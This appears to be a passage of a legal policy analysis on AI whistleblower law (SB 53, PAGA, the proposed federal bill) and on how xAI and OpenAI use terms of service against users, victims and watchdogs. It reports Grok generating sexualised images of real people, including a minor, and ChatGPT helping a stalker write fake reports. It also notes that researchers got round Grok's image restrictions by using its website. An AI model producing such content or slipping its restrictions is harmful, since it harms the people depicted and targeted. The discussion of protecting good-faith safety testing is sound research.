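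SB 53's whistleblower rules are in the Labor Code, unlike its duty to follow a framework. Safety staff could therefore probably use PAGA to challenge an unlawful nondisclosure agreement, though no such case is publicly known. If 200 employees worked under one for 26 pay periods, a penalty of $100 per employee per pay period would total $520,000, of which the state would receive $338,000. A developer that had taken all reasonable steps to comply might owe only $78,000. A judge could also order the company to drop the agreement. A Google employee has already used PAGA to challenge the company's confidentiality rules. A California appeals court let the case proceed in *Doe v. Google* (2020), and Google later settled for $27 million.

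The SEC's Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the agency about a possible securities law violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. Only the SEC can enforce the rule, and it can act before a company silences anybody. In 2015 the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 for using a form in which it threatened to discipline employees who discussed internal investigations without permission, although the SEC knew of nobody whom the form had stopped from contacting it. LawAI notes that the OpenAI whistleblowers relied on this rule in a letter to the SEC.

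The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, the federal bill that Grassley introduced in 2025, would create broader rights that "may not be waived or altered by any contract." Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) write in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill would cover former employees and independent contractors, and would stop employers from using arbitration clauses signed before the dispute. Staff could report a substantial and specific danger even if the developer had broken no law, but they would have to show that the company had failed to respond appropriately. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete that condition because a company could cite almost any response as a defence.

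The bill protects reports of federal violations but not state ones, so an engineer who reported only a breach of SB 53 would also have to show a danger. It also does not cover people who test models for an outside evaluation organisation under a partnership with the developer. Gitau and colleagues recommend adding a ban like Rule 21F-17, which would let officials act against the agreement itself.

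### An engineer who signed all three

Suppose the engineer in the running example accepted an arbitration clause and a nondisclosure agreement when she joined. The developer skipped the loss-of-control assessment, falsely told a federal agency that it had done the assessment, and dismissed her when she objected. She then took $100,000 in severance pay and released every claim "known or unknown, including claims on behalf of any government."

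She can still report the missing assessment to California's attorney general. SB 53 does not mention former employees, but the developer made the nondisclosure agreement while she worked there, and the trade-secret immunity protects her whether or not she still works there. She should go through a lawyer and hand over only the documents needed for the report. If she gives the same documents to a newspaper, the developer could sue her.

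She has probably lost her claim over her own dismissal, because it belonged to her and she settled it for money after the dispute had begun. Even without the release, she would have had to take that claim to an arbitrator.

A PAGA suit over the nondisclosure agreement may survive the release. In *Kim v. Reins International* (2020), the California Supreme Court held that a worker who had settled his own wage claims could still sue for the state's penalties. The developer could send her claim for the $2,600 in penalties for violations against her to arbitration. The decision in *Leeper* will determine whether she can drop that claim and take the rest straight to court. She also has to send her notice within a year of the last violation against her.

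The qui tam suit over the false certification could be worth far more, but whether she can bring it depends on what the federal government knew when she signed the release. If it knew nothing, *Green* allows her to sue even though the release covers claims brought for the government. If she had already told the Justice Department and it had investigated, the developer would rely on *Hall* to argue that the release bars her suit. A report to her manager or to California's attorney general would not by itself inform the federal government. Her safest course would have been to file the qui tam suit before signing anything, because the developer could then not settle the claim with her without the government's consent.

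## Terms of service at xAI and OpenAI, and the people they are used against

People usually accept an AI company's terms of service by opening an account or typing a question. The terms may send any dispute to arbitration or to a court the company chose, and xAI has invoked them even against people suing over what other users did with its chatbot. A nonprofit that wants to enforce a frontier AI rule is safest if nobody acting for it has ever accepted the developer's terms, but few AI watchdogs can avoid using the products they monitor.

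### What users agree to

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) include "important provisions for resolving disputes through arbitration." Users must contact the company before starting a case, give up class actions and accept special rules for arbitrations filed in bulk, according to *Are Your Terms of Use Enforceable?*, a note by the American law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. Business customers must also arbitrate, and can recover no more than they paid OpenAI in the previous 12 months, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*. A firm that had paid $6,000 in that time could recover at most $6,000, even if a model wiped all its records.

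xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok and is now SpaceX's AI division, prefers courts in Texas. Its 2025 terms required users to bring disputes "exclusively in the state and federal courts in Tarrant County, Texas," as quoted in PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid as court finds Grok terms too faint to bind*. After a change in October 2026, disputes go to Texas courts under Texas law, with arbitration as a fallback, and users give up class actions, according to ConductAtlas. Users must also indemnify xAI, which means paying its legal costs and any damages when their own activity leads to a claim against it. The social network X, which belongs to the same group, caps its liability to a user at $100, according to altFINS's *How the new X terms of service gives Grok permission*.

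Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* take effect when a customer consents electronically or first uses the service, whichever comes first. Anyone who accepts them for an organisation must have "the legal authority to bind that entity." Anthropic has been less insistent on arbitration than OpenAI. Its 2025 consumer terms sent disputes to courts in San Francisco.

OpenAI and xAI have separate terms for Europe, where consumers can generally sue in their own country's courts whatever the contract provides.

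### Users who had no clear notice

Terms bind only people who agreed to them. Austin Skaggs, a Grok user in California, sued xAI in May 2026, claiming that it had disclosed users' private queries to other companies. xAI asked to move the case to Texas. On 13 August, Judge Beth Labson Freeman refused because Skaggs had never received proper notice of the terms.

Under California law, a website can bind a user who has not read its terms if it gives reasonably conspicuous notice of them and the user then does something that clearly shows agreement. Grok's sign-up page had four buttons for creating an account. Below them were a line for people who already had one, an empty space, and a grey notice that anyone who continued agreed to the terms. Freeman reasoned that a new user would choose a button and have no reason to read further. On the chat page, the notice was at the very bottom, far below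 the question box, and its links were not underlined. She accepted that someone who regularly asked Grok about his health and finances should expect some terms to apply, but held that this did not make up for the poor notice.

In *Rose v. X.AI*, Judge Noël Wise reached the same conclusion about the same sign-up page on 22 October. Devin Rose had opened a free account in March 2025 and later paid $30 for a month's subscription to SuperGrok. He alleges that xAI renewed it without making this clear and charged him for three more months. xAI wanted arbitration under the terms it said he had accepted when he opened the free account. According to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force Arbitration in SuperGrok Auto-Renewal Class Action* (2026), Wise noted that the page did not require users to acknowledge the terms, unlike the pages in earlier cases that companies had won.

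These rulings will help past users more than future ones. xAI could fix the problem by making users tick a box, and *Grok’s TOS Formation Failed*, a law professor's analysis on Eric Goldman's blog, calls the necessary changes "trivially easy to implement." OpenAI may face a similar challenge. ChatGPT's home page has a notice at the bottom that anyone who sends a message agrees to the terms, and Frankfurt Kurnit thinks users could easily miss it. A privacy class action filed in May 2026 may test whether the notice is enough to bind users.

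A watchdog would find it harder than Skaggs did to claim ignorance. xAI and its affiliates won several earlier cases, including two in which the plaintiffs conceded that they had seen the terms. An organisation that reads AI companies' policies for its work will often have to concede the same, and may have quoted the terms in a report. Even an organisation that has not read the terms can be bound by them. Feds for Freedom, a group opposed to vaccine mandates, told a court that it had not read Instagram's terms, but the judge held that clear notice was enough, according to *Court Upholds Instagram’s TOS* on Eric Goldman's blog.

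### Ashley St. Clair and the Texas clause

In January 2026, Ashley St. Clair, a political commentator who has a child with xAI's founder, Elon Musk, sued xAI in New York. She alleged that other X users had asked Grok to undress her in photographs and that it had complied, even with a picture of her at 14. xAI responded by suing her in Texas for $75,000, according to *Mother of Elon Musk's son sues his xAI over AI-deepfake images* (Delouya, 2026). St. Clair was an X user herself, and the company argued that its terms obliged her to bring any dispute with it or its affiliates in Tarrant County.

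According to *Why Ashley St. Clair, MAGA influencer and Elon Musk's ex, is taking* (Nolan, 2026), St. Clair answered that the terms were irrelevant because she was suing over images made without her consent, not over her own use of the platform. Her argument is sensible, since someone who had never joined X could have suffered the same harm without having any contract with the company. But a clause that covers "any disputes" between two parties does not depend on who typed the prompt.

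On 23 June, a federal judge in New York enforced the clause. PPC Land notes that St. Clair had conceded seeing the terms, which distinguished her case from Skaggs's. She asked a higher court to intervene, but in July the judge refused to delay the transfer to Texas while she waited (Mealey's, *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images*, 2026).

xAI's own suit could worry a nonprofit more than the transfer. St. Clair asked the Texas court to dismiss it, arguing that the legal fees xAI had run up in New York could not support a claim for breach of contract, according to Brewer (2026), in *Mother Of Musk's Child Calls XAI Contract Breach Claim Faulty*. American litigants normally pay their own lawyers, win or lose. If a company can recover its fees as damages because the plaintiff chose the wrong court, it has a way around that rule, and a small nonprofit could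 owe a large sum before any judge considers whether the developer broke the law.

On 20 October, the Texas judge refused to dismiss xAI's suit (Clough 2026, *Ashley St. Clair Can't Toss XAI Forum Clause Suit*). The ruling lets the claim proceed but does not establish that St. Clair owes anything. In November she opposed xAI's request to win without a trial, arguing that she had never signed the contract (Brewer 2026, *Ashley St. Clair Says Summary Judgment Improper In XAI Suit*). Her earlier concession makes that argument harder but does not rule it out, because a person can see terms without accepting them.

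The choice of court may matter too. The Texas case is before Judge Reed O'Connor, according to Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair* (2026). Nolan reported that O'Connor has owned stock in Tesla, Musk's car company, and has sometimes declined to step aside from cases involving X. Since 2024, X has sent federal suits to a district that does not include its headquarters. Goldman called this "a form of judge shopping" in KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*.

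### People harmed by someone else's use

A proposed class action over Grok's sexual images, filed in California in January 2026, includes people on both sides of the distinction St. Clair wanted to draw. Three of its four plaintiffs use X and allege that Grok altered photographs they had posted there. xAI argued that each had twice clicked "Got it" on a notice about new terms and kept using X until June. The plaintiffs replied that xAI had not shown what any of them saw when they signed up. One had joined in 2009, when the terms did not yet bind users to future changes.

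The fourth plaintiff, known as South Carolina Roe, is not alleged to use X. She claims that her father used Grok to make sexual images of her as a minor, which he did not share on X. xAI's argument about the "Got it" button could not apply to her.

On 28 September, a federal judge declined to pause the case or send it to Texas, according to Konnath (2026). That decision alone does not settle whether the terms bind people like Roe, because a judge may keep a case together for practical reasons when only some plaintiffs have accepted a clause.

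Two suits against OpenAI involve victims with no known account. In 2025, a Connecticut man who had been using ChatGPT killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate says she never used ChatGPT. OpenAI asked a federal judge to dismiss a suit over her death because of a related case over her son's. MLex's *OpenAI must face US claims over woman's death, plaintiff says* (2026) reports that the estate answered that the two deaths were separate injuries. The reported dispute was about the overlap between the cases, not ChatGPT's terms.

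The other victim, suing as Jane Doe, alleges that her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to write dozens of fake psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family and colleagues. According to Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026), OpenAI closed his account in August 2025 for activity involving "Mass Casualty Weapons," rejected his appeal, and restored the account the next day. In November, Doe told OpenAI that he was stalking her. It called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but, she alleges, did nothing. Police arrested him in January 2026 after he threatened her.

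The complaint does not mention Doe having an account. It cites OpenAI's usage policies, which ban harassment and the scoring of people by their behaviour. Citing them could have been risky, since a person who sues to enforce a contract may have to accept the rest of it, including an arbitration clause. But Doe's claims are for negligence, defective design, failure to warn and unfair competition. She uses the policies to show that OpenAI recognised the danger, and does not seek damages for violations of them.

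| Plaintiff | Account with the company or its affiliate | Did the company rely on its terms? | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin Skaggs | Grok | Yes, to move the case to Texas | Case stays in California |
| Devin Rose | Grok | Yes, to force arbitration | Case stays in court |
| Ashley St. Clair | X | Yes, to move the case and to sue her | Judge orders transfer to Texas; xAI's suit continues |
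| Three plaintiffs in the deepfake class action | X | Yes, to move the case to Texas | Case stays in California |
| South Carolina Roe | None alleged | Not on the basis of her own consent | Case stays in California |
| Suzanne Adams's estate | None, according to the estate | Not in the reported dispute | No known ruling on terms |
| Jane Doe | None mentioned in her complaint | Not known | No known ruling on terms |

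### When a contract reaches someone who never signed it

Courts sometimes apply a contract to someone who did not sign it. In *Arthur Andersen v. Carlisle* (2009), the US Supreme Court held that ordinary state contract law determines when an arbitration clause extends beyond its signatories.

In *Jensen v. U-Haul* (2017), a California appeals court refused to hold a worker to an arbitration clause that his supervisor had signed. Virgil Jensen was injured when a tyre failed on a truck he was driving for work. His supervisor had rented the truck from U-Haul under a contract containing the clause. U-Haul argued that the clause also bound Jensen because the contract benefited him, because the supervisor had acted as his agent, and because he could not sue over the truck while rejecting the contract under which he was using it. The court rejected all three arguments. Someone injured by a chatbot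 they never used has an even stronger case against arbitration, since Jensen was at least using the rented truck.

Of the arguments that a nonprofit is bound by the terms of service, agency is the most likely to succeed. An agent is someone with authority to act for another person or organisation. If a nonprofit asks a researcher to open a business account and test a model, her acceptance of the terms probably binds the nonprofit, whereas her private account normally binds only her. A bounty hunter who works alone can't rely on this separation, because any account is the hunter's own.

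Estoppel prevents people from claiming the benefits of a contract while escaping its burdens. In California, it usually applies when a claim depends on the contract or is closely bound up with it. The nonprofit in the running example would sue because SB 53 requires the developer to carry out the assessment promised in its framework. That duty would exist even if the developer had no terms of service, so estoppel should fail. In *B.F. v. Amazon* (2021), a federal appeals court used similar reasoning to protect children who claimed Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, had recorded them without consent. Their parents had accepted Amazon's arbitration clause, but the children relied on privacy law, not on their parents' contracts.

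The Unfair Competition Law requires the nonprofit to prove a loss, and the loss it chooses could weaken its position. If it relies on the subscription fee it paid to test the model, it is suing as a dissatisfied customer, which invites the developer to cite the customer contract. If it relies on staff time spent warning the public, its loss is unrelated to the terms of service.

Someone outside a contract can also enforce it if the parties made it for that person's benefit, but must then accept its conditions, including any arbitration clause. Under *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019), a California court asks, among other things, whether helping the outsider was a motivating purpose of the contract. A ban on harassment plainly helps potential victims, but a company may have written it mainly to protect itself. A nonprofit or bounty hunter has little reason to make this argument, since a frontier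 AI rule would impose a clearer duty without an arbitration clause.

Some plaintiffs sue on a claim that originally belonged to a user. In California, an estate suing over a dead user's own injuries is bound by the user's arbitration agreement, but relatives suing over their own loss usually are not. A nonprofit that bought a user's claim would also take on its restrictions. If a nonprofit sued on behalf of its members, the developer would probably argue that the members' contracts applied. A bounty hunter or relator whose claim comes from the state is in a better position, because the state never accepted the terms. But if that person also has an account, the developer can raise the question employers have raised under California's Private Attorneys General Act, which is whether one person's contract can restrict a claim held for the state.

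### Old accounts and unrelated disputes

A nonprofit that accepted the terms can still argue that they do not cover its dispute. In 2024, Jeffrey Piccolo sued Disney after his wife ate at a restaurant in its Florida resort and died of an allergic reaction. Disney argued that he had agreed to arbitrate when he signed up for a trial of its streaming service years earlier. It dropped the argument after public criticism, so no court ruled on it.

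Judges have disagreed in less extreme cases. In *Revitch v. DirecTV* (2020), a man sued the television company DirecTV over unwanted calls. He had signed a mobile phone contract with AT&T, which later acquired DirecTV, and the contract required him to arbitrate disputes with AT&T's affiliates. The Ninth Circuit refused to enforce that requirement because he could not have expected his phone contract to cover a company that became an affiliate years later. The Fourth Circuit enforced a very similar clause in *Mey v. DirecTV* the same year.

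xAI's Texas rule could affect the four nonprofits that sued five AI companies in November 2026. Many nonprofits post on X, and xAI's terms extend the rule to affiliates such as X, according to Visualping's *xAI Adds Grokipedia, Tightens Legal Protections in New Terms*. SpaceX's AI division could argue that a plaintiff with an account must sue in Texas. The nonprofits would answer that a case about developing superintelligence is unrelated to posting messages or asking Grok questions. Their answer would be stronger than St. Clair's, because her case involved images of her that other users made with Grok and shared on X. None of the five companies is known to have raised its terms in the nonprofits' case.

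### Losing a claim or having to bring it elsewhere

A liability cap limits only money, so it has little effect on a nonprofit seeking a court order, but it could leave a customer who accepted it with little to recover in damages. California's Civil Code, however, voids contracts that exempt people from responsibility for their own fraud, wilful injury or violation of the law. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), the state's supreme court held that a company cannot cap its damages for wilful injury either.

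Time limits can end any kind of claim. Visualping reported that xAI had cut the period for federal claims from two years to one. A watchdog may need more than a year to discover that a developer secretly skipped an assessment. Class waivers preserve each user's claim but make small ones uneconomic, because a lawyer would cost more than the $90 a user might recover from xAI.

X's terms also bar many "representative" proceedings, according to CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone*. A developer might use similar wording against a nonprofit that claims to represent the public. In California, the *McGill* rule would help the nonprofit if the contract barred it from seeking an order protecting the public in any forum.

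A forum clause can defeat a case by changing where it is heard. Suppose the nonprofit has an account and sues xAI under California's Unfair Competition Law over a missing assessment. In Tarrant County, xAI would argue that Texas law governs, which could leave the nonprofit without the California statute its claim depends on. The nonprofit would also face the Texas standing rule that defeated Felipe Gomez in his suit against the abortion doctor Alan Braid.

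Where the nonprofit first files therefore matters, because federal judges enforce valid forum clauses in all but exceptional cases under *Atlantic Marine v. U.S. District Court* (2013), while California's state courts have more freedom to refuse. In *America Online v. Superior Court* (2001), former subscribers claimed that AOL had kept charging them after they cancelled. Their contract required them to sue in Virginia, but a California appeals court refused to enforce that clause because they would have lost protections that California does not let consumers waive, including the right to bring a class action. The nonprofit could make the same argument about the right to seek an order protecting the public.

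Sometimes a nonprofit can use the terms itself. X sued the media watchdog Media Matters in Texas after the group reported that advertisements were appearing beside extremist posts, and X's affiliates sued in other countries. Media Matters then sued X in California, claiming that X's terms at the time required disputes to be heard there. X asked the court to dismiss or move the case, arguing in part that its liability cap would keep any award below the minimum for a federal suit. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused both requests in its *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss and/or Transfer* (2025).

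### Bans on testing and scraping

Terms of service can also make a claim harder to prove, even when they do not cover it. The Midas Project needed only published documents to question OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, but a group that wants to show that a promised safeguard does not work has to try to get past it, which is often called jailbreaking. X's 2026 terms forbid users to bypass its controls by jailbreaking or similar methods, according to altFINS, and OpenAI's consumer terms have long contained a comparable ban. A judge can usually still admit evidence gathered in breach of a contract, but the company may close the tester's account or sue.

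Outside tests have already produced useful evidence about Grok. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok generated about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days around the start of 2026. Nolan reported that after xAI announced restrictions, the European nonprofit AI Forensics found that people could avoid them by using Grok's own website instead of X.

X had sued the Center in 2023 over earlier research on hate speech, for which the group had scraped (automatically collected) posts. X claimed to have lost millions of dollars when advertisers left. In 2024, a federal judge dismissed the case, holding that X was trying to punish the Center for what it had published. The claimed losses came from advertisers' reactions to the reports, not from the scraping. X's terms now charge $15,000 for every million posts that someone collects in a day without permission, so X can avoid having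 to prove a loss. A nonprofit could still challenge the sum as a penalty, but only after incurring the charge.

Breaking a website's terms is not necessarily a crime. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that scraping public profiles probably did not violate the federal anti-hacking statute. But a trial judge later found that hiQ, a data company, had broken its contract with LinkedIn, and hiQ agreed to a $500,000 judgment. The Justice Department told prosecutors in 2022 not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy does not bind companies, and testing whether a chatbot will help a stalker may not count as security research.

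In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues found that AI companies' terms discouraged independent safety testing, and that existing protections for security researchers left out much of this work. They proposed that companies promise not to sue people who test in good faith and disclose flaws responsibly, and not to close their accounts. The promise about accounts matters because a ban can end a research project in minutes, long before any lawsuit. Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen while he was testing whether its image generator reproduced frames from films.

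Longpre and colleagues relied mainly on voluntary commitments, which a company can write narrowly or withdraw when the findings are embarrassing. American legislators and officials have offered little more. In 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI safety research from the law against bypassing digital locks. It concluded that researchers' difficulties came mostly from companies' control over accounts, which an exemption would not change.

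The European Union's Digital Services Act gives qualifying researchers a legal right to access public data on the largest online platforms. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches, including terms that barred those researchers from scraping. The right covers research into risks on platforms, so it would help someone counting Grok's images on X more than someone checking a developer's internal safeguards.

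The evidence Jane Doe needed most was in her stalker's conversations with ChatGPT, which no test would have revealed. She had based her complaint on messages he sent her and emails he copied her on. In Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026), her lawyers asked the court to make OpenAI hand over the full logs. OpenAI had agreed to suspend his account but not to give her the records. The obstacle is the user's privacy more than any contract, and judges can work around it. In the copyright litigation against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. Anonymized logs would not be enough for Doe, who needs to know what one particular man was planning.

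Legislators writing a frontier AI law could build on SB 53's ban on contracts that silence safety staff. The law could make terms of service unenforceable against anyone who tests in good faith whether a developer is following its framework. Developers would object that any jailbreaker who got caught could then claim to be a researcher. To address this, the law could require testers to register their plans beforehand with a university or public agency, notify the developer early of dangerous flaws, and leave other users' data alone.
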